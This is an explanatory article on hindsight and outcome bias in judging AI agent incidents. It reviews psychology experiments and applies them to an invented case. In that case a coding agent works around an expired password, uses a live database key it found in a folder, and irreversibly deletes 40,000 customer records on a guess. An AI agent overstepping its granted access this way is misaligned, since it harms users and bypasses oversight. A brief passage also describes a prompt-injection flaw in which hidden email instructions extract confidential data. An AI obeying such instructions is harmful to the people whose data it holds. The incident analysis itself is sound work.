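# Hindsight and outcome bias in public analysis of AI agent incidents

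## What an AI agent incident is and how judgement of it can go wrong

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are errors people make when judging an event after learning how it ended. Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more predictable than it was, because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it turned out badly. Psychologists have studied both since the 1970s and 1980s, often using short invented stories about doctors and gamblers.

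An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or an account. Agents delete files, send emails and spend money on people's behalf, and sometimes this goes wrong. When it does, the public tends to hear about the damage first and the circumstances later, if at all. Nearly everyone who comments therefore knows the outcome before knowing what information the people involved had, which can lead to both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

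### The parts of an agent and who controls them

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software feeds it text, reads its output and carries out the actions the output calls for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The scaffolding also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes with every use of the product. The other parts of an agent are its tools and the passwords and keys that make them work.

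What an agent can do depends on its tools, permissions and autonomy as well as the model's ability. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for companies by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it can decide when and how to act). An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, however badly the model reasons. Autonomy depends largely on how often a human has to approve something. A person may approve every step, approve only critical steps such as deleting a database, or review the record afterwards. The framework recommends a human checkpoint before irreversible actions, and gives permanent deletion as its first example. This description is based on version 1.0, from January 2026; IMDA published version 1.5 in May.

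Different companies usually control the different parts. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, as it stood at the end of 2025, for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese firms ran their own models. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent. Control is more divided in HubSpot's Breeze, where OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot runs the product, and a business customer fills in a template with the agent's instructions. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will use the agent for, and those customers have no way to inspect the model.

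The model is the trained language model that chooses the agent's actions. ("Chooses" is shorthand and does not imply human-like intentions, a caveat Staufer and colleagues also give about their own wording.) The developer is the company that trained the model. A platform is a company whose product runs the agent or hosts the systems on which it acts. Those are often two separate companies, in which case an analyst needs to say which one they mean. The user is the person or organisation that set the agent its task and gave it access. IMDA also treats toolmakers as a separate group and distinguishes the organisation that deploys an agent from the individuals who use it. Analysts sometimes need those finer divisions.

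### An invented incident

A firm that lets holiday cottages keeps a live booking database with its customers' records and a test copy with made-up bookings. An engineer asks a coding agent to delete old records from the test copy. The agent has done a dozen such jobs without trouble, and the engineer has switched off the setting that requires approval before each command.

This time the password for the test database has expired. The agent searches the project folder, finds another key in a configuration file and uses it. The key belongs to the live database. In its reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do, the agent writes that this is probably the test copy under a new name. It then deletes 40,000 customer records. The firm recovers most of them from a six-day-old backup, but every booking made since that backup is gone.

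This case is made up but plausible. Ezell and colleagues mention a real one from 2024, in which an agent with remote access to someone's computer changed the system until it no longer worked.

Each of the four contributed something to the deletion:

- The model's output treated a guess about the database as settled and went straight on to an irreversible command.
- The developer had rewarded the model in training for finishing tasks, and so had made it more likely to work around an obstacle than to stop and ask.
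- Two platforms were involved. The coding platform, whose product ran the agent, offered one switch for all approvals, so an engineer who was tired of confirming harmless commands also lost the warning about deletion. The hosting platform, which stored the databases, issued keys that could read, write and delete alike, and it carried out a mass deletion the moment the command arrived.
- The user, meaning the cottage firm, had left a live key in a folder that the agent could search. Its engineer had also asked for "the test system" without naming a database.

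Had any one of these been different, the records would probably have survived.

The deletion is an incident, meaning an event in which the use of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. This definition is close to the wording of Ezell and colleagues; legal definitions are narrower. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. If the hosting platform had refused the command because the key was read-only, the cottage firm would have had a near miss, even though the model, the engineer and the coding platform would have done exactly the same things.

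People who collect these cases disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm has occurred. Individual papers can also use the term loosely. Ezell and colleagues use the heading "incident" for EchoLeak, a flaw through which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so it was a near miss unless an attacker had already exploited it.

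### Two different mistakes

Suppose the coding platform has records of 1,000 earlier clean-up jobs with approvals switched off, and that in two of them the agent altered the wrong system. A competent person who had seen those records would have put the risk of the cottage firm's job at about 1 in 500. That estimate describes the harm's foreseeability, which is how likely it would have seemed to a competent person with the information available beforehand. After the deletion, a commentator reads about the expired password and the stray key, and writes that the engineer faced a 1 in 5 risk that morning. The commentator is showing hindsight bias by treating the password and the key as things the engineer could see, when the engineer knew about neither.

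Outcome bias concerns a separate matter, whether the engineer decided well in letting the agent run without approvals. Imagine a second cottage firm that gives the same agent the same job with the same settings. It too has a live key lying in the folder, and its engineer knows exactly what the first one knew. Here the test password still works. The agent deletes the made-up bookings and nobody gives it another thought. A reviewer who calls the first engineer reckless and the second one efficient has outcome bias, and has it even while putting the risk at 1 in 500 in both firms. (The second firm had a near miss as well, of the kind that nobody ever reports.)

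Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, also distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias, using the example of a patient who dies after a risky operation. People show hindsight bias if they exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, and outcome bias if they think less of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died.

The clearest evidence that outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias comes from experiments that state the probability in advance. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students the story of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician decides to operate. In one version the man recovers, and in the other he dies. Students rated the quality of the thinking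 behind the decision lower, on average, when he died. Both versions stated the 8% risk, so a changed estimate of the risk probably doesn't explain the lower ratings.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with cash gambles. They told the students that a fair roulette wheel settled every result and that the person choosing had no further information. The students still rated a choice lower when it turned out badly. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, later repeated the bypass story with 692 people. Each read only one ending and had to give the death rate correctly before rating anything. Those who read that the patient died rated the decision lower.

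Hindsight bias can also occur alone, since it does not require anyone to rate a decision. An analyst may write that the password was bound to lapse during some job, and overstate how obvious that was, without judging anyone. Or the analyst may believe the one-in-five odds and still not fault the engineer, because the firm's written procedure told engineers to switch approvals off for test jobs. Blank and colleagues point out that outcome bias depends on whether the result was good or bad, whereas hindsight bias requires only knowing the result.

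Baron and Hershey thought it likely that hindsight bias feeds outcome bias, with harm that looks obvious making the person who ran the risk look careless, but they did not test this. Blank and colleagues did, about two weeks after the 2012 Olympics closed, by asking 282 people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to award them to London was. People who thought the Games were a success rated the decision more highly, and so did people who thought a success had been foreseeable. There was no sign that the first effect worked through the second.

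This is only a correlation, from an event most respondents thought had gone well, and Blank and colleagues expect the answer to differ from case to case. But it suggests that correcting one bias may leave the other in place. A commentator who sees the platform's records may accept the figure of 1 in 500 and still call the engineer reckless.

### Cause, blame and prevention

Public argument about an incident often treats three questions as one: what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, and what change would prevent a repeat. The expired password shows that the answers can differ. It was certainly a cause, because the agent would not have looked for another key if the password had worked. But expiring passwords are ordinary good practice, so nobody deserves blame for this one, and it would be foolish for the firm to make its passwords permanent in response.

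Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a causal chain from accident research in fields such as aviation. They divide the causes into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors, their term for visible failures in how the agent took in, understood or acted on its situation. The cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, and it results from the other two. A headline such as "AI deletes company's data" covers only the cognitive error and leaves out the system and contextual factors that led to it.

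To be blamed for an incident, a person must have done more than contribute to it. Blame also depends on what they knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. Considering the outcome is easier to justify when assigning blame than when rating a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because serious damage can suggest negligence when nobody can tell what the person knew. They therefore asked the students they studied about the quality of the thinking and avoided the word "responsible". If an analyst asks "who was responsible?", one reader may answer about punishment and another about competence.

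Sidhu and colleagues treat prevention as the main goal of incident analysis. The best remedy may be a change by a party that did nothing wrong. The hosting platform may deserve no blame if instant deletion was normal in its industry and clearly documented, but a one-day delay on mass deletions would have saved the bookings. Dismissing the engineer would leave the live key in the folder, where another agent could find it.

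| Party | What blame would depend on | A change that would help prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether its own tests had shown the model working around failed logins, and whether it warned anyone | Train the model to stop and ask when a password fails |
| Coding platform | Whether the settings page made clear that the switch also covered deletion | Keep approval for deletions on, whatever the switch says |
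| Hosting platform | Whether customers could have had a key with narrower powers | Hold mass deletions for a day before carrying them out |
| User | Whether the firm knew that the live key was in the folder | Give the agent a key that opens only the test database |

The model has no row of its own because any change to it has to go through the developer.

Each step of the analysis relies on the one before. The analyst first establishes what the agent did from its activity log, the stored record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and reasoning traces. The analyst then reconstructs what a competent person could have foreseen, and after that divides responsibility among the model, developer, platform and user. Finally, the analyst chooses which cases to learn from and reports them.

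## How much knowing the outcome changes judgement

An analyst who works through those steps already knows the outcome. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge shifts judgement, usually by giving everyone the same description of a situation and varying only what they are told about how it ended. Any reliable difference in their answers therefore comes from the ending. The experiments concern wars, surgical operations, gambles and road accidents, not AI agents, so they can show that a shift is likely in an agent incident but not how large it will be.

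### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and suited to fighting in the mountains. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The passage stopped before the end of the war and was followed by four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

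Fischhoff randomly divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened, so three groups unknowingly read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose similarly, from 21.3% to 38.4%, among students who had read that the Gurkhas won.

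Fischhoff ran the experiment six times in all, using different students and three further passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons between a group that knew an ending and a group that did not, the group that knew it rated it as more probable. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was 23.4, for the British victory, so quoting that result alone overstates the typical effect. Only 2.1% of the students who knew an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

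A large relative change in a small risk can look minor in percentage points, so Fischhoff also compared the odds. Knowing an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and the less likely the ending had seemed, the bigger the multiple. One ending of the Atlanta passage went from 11.2% to 30.6%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. This pattern matters here because agent incidents are often unlikely beforehand, but none of Fischhoff's endings started below 6%. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, because if a group that wasn't told the ending happens to guess too low, the ending looks both less likely and more inflated by hindsight. Doubling the odds would turn the cottage firm's risk of 1 in 500 into about 1 in 250. The invented commentator who wrote 1 in 5 went much further, after also learning about the password and the key.

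The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the result. In a run with 80 Hebrew-speaking students, the statement about officers learning caution scored 4.28 among those given no ending, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The statement that the campaign was "not glorious" scored 4.50 with no ending, 5.89 with a Gurkha victory, and about the same as the no-ending score with a British victory. Knowing the ending therefore changed which facts the students thought had mattered. Similarly, an agent's activity log can run to thousands of lines, but after a deletion people tend to quote the one in which the agent guessed that it had found the test copy.

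Some of this could be sensible learning, since an ending may teach a reader something about colonial wars. Fischhoff's second experiment addressed this by asking eighty students who had read passages with endings to answer "as you would have had you not known what happened". The correct answer was then the one uninformed students had given, regardless of what the ending had taught. The eighty students' estimates were higher than that by 9.2 points on average, and higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. The difference between 9.2 and the original 10.8 could easily be chance, so the instruction to ignore the ending had little or no effect.

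The Gurkha passage was an exception. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from students who had not been told of one. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error. The experiment also had a design weakness because its uninformed answers came from the students in the first experiment, not from a new group. A third experiment, with 94 students, had its own uninformed group and asked everyone to guess how students elsewhere who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher on average than those who did not, and guessed higher in 14 of 16 comparisons. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to that of a commentator who asks what an engineer should have foreseen.

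People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher numbers than they had for events they believed had happened, and lower numbers for events that had not.

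### Repeat studies and the average effect

Researchers compare results like these using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If d is 0, the two groups have the same average. If d is 0.60 and the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group is above about 73% of the lower group.

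The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public list of repeat studies, records three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's findings, one successful and two failed. The successful one was by Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. They repeated the second experiment, the one with the instruction to ignore the ending, with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. They also repeated an experiment on judgements about the future from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), with 608 people, and found an average d of 0.40.

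Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians in a preregistered study. They found no significant difference between people who knew an ending and people who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12. Their abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which looks like a misprint because the estimate is normally in the middle of the interval. A lower limit of −0.13 would fit, and the result would then be compatible with no bias.

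The other failure is by Pinto (2024), who also found no significant difference. It may not be separate evidence, because both studies also covered depressive symptoms and Pinto and Seda appear to be the same person. The atlas lists Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto as an author of *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), while the journal's page for that paper lists Leonardo Seda. The two reports could even share participants, so it is safer to count them as one failure.

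That failure is still evidence against a large effect. If the 431 people were spread evenly over Fischhoff's five conditions, each condition had about 86. Comparing groups of that size would detect a true d of 0.60 about 97% of the time, so an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found was probably absent from this sample. It would detect a true d of 0.39 only about 72% of the time, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. The choice of passage may also matter, since the Gurkha story produced almost no effect under this instruction in 1975. The Brazilian study also used emotionally neutral outcomes and asked people to imagine not knowing them, so it did not test how people remember their own predictions or how they judge an event in which somebody lost something.

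Reviews of many studies give a figure between the two results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. Of those 95 studies, 83 were published, and journals have tended to prefer positive findings, so the true average may be lower. The size of the effect also varies a lot. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found signs that almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects. Results from such quizzes are a poor guide to how people judge an accident.

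Long-time researchers of hindsight bias disagree about how general it is. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviews studies that found it in many experimental and real-world settings, and connects it with problems in medical diagnosis, patent law and safety engineering. He adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Hartmut Blank, who led the survey on the London Olympics, has become more sceptical. In 2026 he and five colleagues reported on 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. If hindsight bias affects scientists, those who had registered their predictions beforehand should have been less inclined to find their results expected, but there was almost no correlation between the two (−0.01). Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes their conclusion that the generality of the bias "has been overestimated".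 The poster study is only indirect evidence for that, because the researchers might have had the bias and registration might not have prevented it.

Hindsight bias is probably real, but modest on average and inconsistent across settings. Analysts should expect it without assuming that every commentator has it.

### The same decision after success and failure

The evidence for outcome bias has fewer gaps but comes from fewer studies. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation with its stated 8% risk of death. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were closer, at 1.00 when he lived and 0.75 when he died.

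Each student saw both endings of every such story, with other cases in between. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which should have reduced the bias. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of all matched pairs, rated the successful version higher in 44%, and rated the failed version higher in 9%.

In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, each person saw only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating, and the gap was larger. The average rating of a physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). For a patient's decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). The averages stayed above zero even after a death, and most readers were less approving without condemning the decision. Readers also disagreed more after a death, when ratings of the physician were almost twice as spread out as after a success.

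The replication used only the bypass story, and the team acknowledge that this may have enlarged the effect. No group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them. Gilad Feldman co-authored both this study and the successful replication of Fischhoff's, so the largest recent experiments supporting each bias come from related teams.

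| Study | Comparison | Size | d | Share of the lower group that the average person in the higher group exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ending known or unknown, judging the past | 890 people | 0.60 | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues | Ending known or unknown, judging the future | 608 people | 0.40 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | Ending known or unknown, judging the past | 431 people | 0.12 | 55% |
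| Guilbault and colleagues | Average of hindsight studies | 252 effects | 0.39 | 65% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician's decision, success or death | 345 people | 1.10 | 86% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient's decision, success or death | 347 people | 0.77 | 78% |

The last column is a rough guide because it assumes the answers follow a bell curve. The outcome bias experiments compare people told opposite outcomes, while the hindsight bias experiments compare people told an outcome with people told none. The table therefore doesn't show that outcome bias is two or three times as strong as hindsight bias.

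Many people show outcome bias while rejecting it in principle. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but they had still given better ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count. The effect size (d) was 0.64, though with so few people the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.1.

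Those 44 participants were only about 6% of the sample. The average answer was about 4.3 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that participants should definitely take the outcome into account. They answered this question after giving their rating, so some may have been defending that rating. Still, most participants do not seem to have broken a rule they believed in. Someone who defends the cottage firm's engineer by pointing out that the odds were good may be relying on a principle that the audience does not hold.

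In the gambling experiment, the outcome of a gamble affected how students judged a man's choice even when he had turned the gamble down. He could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and forty students rated his choice on a scale from 30 to −30. Gambling scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, so here the average did cross from approval to disapproval. Baron and Hershey also told students what would have happened to a man who took the safe $200. The students rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off. By the same logic, a manager who refused to give an agent access to the booking database would look wiser after another firm lost its records, and more timid after a year without trouble.

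### More serious harm and more blame

Several studies of accidents suggest that people blame someone more for the same act when the harm is worse. According to Baron and Hershey, Elaine Walster found in 1966 that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was more severe. They also describe a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about lapses by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses judged their colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened. Tostain and Lebreuilly found a similar result in 2008 using an unintentional road accident with either mild or severe consequences.

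Aiyer and colleagues expected to find this pattern but found the reverse. Participants rated the decision-maker's responsibility at 6.01 on a seven-point scale when the operation succeeded and 5.51 when it failed. This may be because "responsible" can mean deserving credit as well as deserving blame. A surgeon gets credit when a patient recovers, but a driver who hits a parked car gets none for having missed a pedestrian.

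The accident studies are a closer match for agent incidents, where discussion starts after damage has occurred. They suggest that people would blame the engineer more for losing 40,000 records than for losing 40, even if the firm's precautions were identical, but how much more is uncertain. Participants' answers may partly reflect their views about punishment, and Walster thought that her participants wanted to believe that accidents are controllable.

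### Why knowing the ending has these effects

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide hindsight bias into three beliefs. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), as when a commentator wrongly remembers having predicted the deletion. The second is inevitability ("it had to happen"), as when a commentator writes that a live key in a searchable folder was certain to end in disaster. The third is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), as when a commentator is sure they could have seen the deletion coming. Foreseeability here means what the judge personally could have foreseen, not what any competent person could have. One experiment suggests that the three beliefs can vary separately, though Roese and Vohs describe the evidence as sparse.

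Memory accounts for part of the bias. When people learn how something ended, they recall the facts that fit the ending more easily and tend to forget the rest. In an experiment by Linda Carli, some participants read about a date that ended in rape. A week later, they misremembered earlier details of the evening in ways that fit that ending.

Hindsight bias may be a side effect of ordinary learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up an earlier study in which people estimated values for a set of items and then learned the correct values of other items of the same kind. Participants' memories of their own estimates moved towards the truth, even though nobody had told them the correct values for those items. Their estimates for new items also improved. If hindsight bias comes from the process that makes people better informed, that would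 help explain why telling them to stop does not work.

People also look for a story that makes sense of what happened, and a good story makes the ending look inevitable. Fischhoff compared this with solving a maze backwards, where the wrong turnings no longer show. Surprising events can also produce a strong bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The cottage firm's loss is easy to explain afterwards as a short chain of events starting with the expired password. But a dozen jobs with the same folder, agent and settings had been uneventful, and nobody tells a story about those. Fischhoff also suggested that people may start from a probability of 100%, since the event did happen, and then not adjust far enough downwards.

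Roese and Vohs report an experiment in which people showed more than twice as much hindsight bias about a traffic accident when they learned about it from an animation rather than from text and diagrams. A screen recording of an agent typing a destructive command might have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test one.

Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain the outcome. In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Two reasons come easily, and people seem to mistake that ease for evidence that the event was predictable.

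Fessel, Epstude and Roese asked people to estimate the likelihood of an outcome repeatedly while they watched a sequence of events unfold. After learning the result, the participants tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the shape of the curve their estimates had followed quite well, including how quickly their confidence had grown, but they placed the whole curve too early. An analyst who reads an AI agent's activity log after a deletion may make the same mistake, recognising correctly that the danger became visible but placing that moment several steps too early.

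Motives can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. People like to think the world is predictable, so they are inclined to see a disaster as foreseeable. But those who had some control over a bad result often claim they could not have foreseen it, because that protects them from blame. Bystanders don't have that motive. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his supporters, who could have done little to prevent it, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Findings on these motives conflict, and Roese and Vohs suggest the difference in control as one possible explanation. If it is right, online commentators tend to overstate how predictable an incident was, while the companies involved tend to understate it. Claims that nobody could have foreseen an incident need as much checking as claims that everyone saw it coming.

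The bias can also pass from writer to reader. The dissertation *I knew it all along* reports that more biased writers produce more distorted accounts, and that reading such an account can increase the reader's own bias. Most people learn about an agent incident from someone else's post or article, and its writer may already have picked out the facts that point to the outcome.

Outcome bias has had less theoretical attention. Baron and Hershey suggested that people learn a useful rule, that bad results often come from bad decisions, and then apply it to cases where it does not hold. They also suggested that knowing the outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. After a patient dies in surgery, for example, the 8% risk seems a stronger reason against operating than it did before. To test this second idea, they asked 41 students how important various reasons were. When a physician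 had decided to operate, the students gave reasons for surgery more weight if it had succeeded. When the patient had decided, there was no reliable difference, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why, so attention is at best a partial explanation. They also suggested, but did not test, that people treat luck as a personal quality, as if some decision-makers could sense what was coming.

Aiyer and colleagues examined whether people's sense of what is normal contributes to outcome bias. Participants who read about a success were more likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation. This belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias, though the team had not planned the analysis in advance and regards it as tentative. Beliefs about responsibility, or about whether outcomes should count, did not explain the bias.

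### Whether expertise protects against the bias

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects reviewers from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs point out that the two large reviews disagree. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that experts showed less of the bias, while Guilbault and colleagues, who used a stricter definition of an expert, found no connection. Physicians show the bias when they look back at a diagnosis.

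Roese and Vohs think that whether expertise reduces hindsight bias depends on the type of expertise. In one experiment, expert and novice baseball players swung real bats at a simulated ball and predicted where each hit would land. A computer then showed them where it had gone, and they tried to recall their prediction. The experts' memories shifted less towards the true result. Like weather forecasters and chess players, they had spent years getting quick and clear feedback. Judges, political experts and clinical psychologists get less feedback, and it is harder to interpret. Expertise might even increase their bias, because an expert can easily explain almost any outcome and may take that ease as a sign that the outcome was predictable.

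Findings on outcome bias in medicine are also mixed. Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which seniority weakened the bias and another in which reminding people of their professional identity strengthened it.

People who analyse agent incidents are probably closer to judges than to weather forecasters, because they get little feedback on their judgements. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet, but an analyst who writes that an engineer should have foreseen a deletion almost never finds out how many other engineers worked with the same settings and lost nothing.

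## When a bad outcome is real evidence of a bad decision

A hindsight shift is the rise in people's estimates of how likely an outcome was once they know it happened. It is hindsight bias only if it is larger than the evidence justifies, and the outcome is part of that evidence. If an agent deletes the wrong database in its first week, its owner is right to think the agent is riskier than it seemed before. Philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars disagree about how much of the shift this reasoning can justify.

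### Inferring earlier evidence from an outcome

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2019) gives two arguments that hindsight shifts are often rational. Suppose a judge is estimating how strongly another person's evidence pointed to some event H, where S is that degree of support, from 0 to 1. The judge shows a hindsight shift if learning that H happened raises the expected value of S, or E(S | H) > E(S).

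One reason a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision is that the person judging the decision rarely has all the evidence the decision-maker had. In a study of a train derailment, mock jurors read expert testimony, an official declaration that the track was hazardous and the railway company's appeal against it. A long-serving railway employee would also have seen the track and would know things that no short briefing could convey. Evidence is more often accurate than misleading, so a derailment makes it more probable that the employee had seen signs of danger.

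The other reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because people can misread evidence. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. One version puts an exposed person's chance of cancer at 0.999, and the other puts it at 0.001. Unable to choose between them, the analyst estimates a particular exposed person's chance at 0.5, then learns that this person has the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should now be 99.9% confident that the first version was right and that the data had pointed strongly to cancer all along.

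People who analyse incidents do misread logs, so they don't need to settle the objection that a perfect reasoner would have known what the data supported. Hedden doubts even that, since a perfect reasoner might have grounds to suspect a mistake.

Both reasons assume that evidence is not generally misleading. Hedden notes that if a demon were planting false evidence, learning that H was true should make the judge think the evidence had pointed against H. AI agents face a real version of this when an attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking email. Well-disguised attacks are more likely to succeed, so an attack's success is some evidence that the email looked harmless.

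People also stop jobs that look dangerous, which limits how much an analyst can infer from the jobs that fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent jobs look dangerous and would go wrong 30% of the time, while the other 900 look safe and go wrong 1% of the time. If all of them ran, about 39 would fail, and 30 of those (77%) would have looked dangerous beforehand. If engineers stop 90 of the dangerous-looking jobs, about 12 fail, and only 3 of those (25%) looked dangerous. A failure is still evidence of warning signs, because 25% of the failed jobs had them compared with about 1% of all the jobs that ran, but most of the failed jobs had none.

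### Other people's estimates and one's own

The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico had already made a similar argument about what other people knew in *Finding Error* (2003). Sanchirico thinks it is rational to use an outcome as evidence of what a person knew if they may have been in a position to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to say everything they knew.

A proposed experiment shows how the inference works. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick an urn, draws a ball, shows it only to the insiders, and puts it back. The outsiders put the chance that this ball was red at 50%. Then everyone sees a second ball from the same urn, and it is red. The chance that this is the mostly red urn is now 75%, so the outsiders should raise their estimate that the first ball was red to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 ×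 0.25, or 62.5%.

Sanchirico compares the insiders to a manufacturer testing its microwave ovens, and the second red ball to an oven exploding in a customer's flat. The explosion makes it more likely that ovens had also exploded in the laboratory. Likewise, the cottage firm's loss makes it somewhat more likely that the developer had seen the model work around failed logins in testing. The loss is much weaker evidence about the engineer, who had no way to know that the password had expired.

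Sanchirico does not extend the argument to people's views of their own past estimates. Someone who asks "what would I have thought without knowing the outcome?" should not use the outcome to answer. In *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin agrees that doing so is always irrational.

According to a later version of Hedden's argument, this does not hold for people whose earlier opinion was vague. Someone who never put a number on a risk has to reconstruct what they thought. If they tend to consider true claims more likely than false ones, they should reconstruct a higher number once they know the event happened. Let H be the claim that the event happened, and P the probability they gave H beforehand. Then E(P | H) > E(P) whenever P is positively correlated with the truth of H.

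The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't apply to anyone who wrote down their original estimate. It also doesn't justify the errors people made in recalling their predictions about President Nixon's trips. For events that happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities, on average, than they had given. If they had used the outcomes well to fill gaps in their memory, their recollections would have been right on average. An analyst who claims to have expected an incident should look for an old message that predicted it.

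### Whether the experiments already allow for this

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replied to Hedden in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). Gerken reduces Hedden's case to two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognise these principles, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. In his view, there is ample evidence for both biases.

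The older literature largely supports Gerken. In 1988 Baron and Hershey distinguished what only the decision-maker knows, which they called Actor Information, from what only the judge knows and what both know. They accepted that an outcome can properly change a judge's beliefs about Actor Information, and they tried to design experiments in which the decision-maker knew nothing the judge didn't. In their view Fischhoff's experiments also met this condition, because students were estimating the answers of people who had read the same passage. Fischhoff has described his contribution as devising tasks that separate hindsight bias from genuine learning. In 1992 Hershey and Baron criticised other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that psychologists could study such judgements without settling whether they were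 biased.

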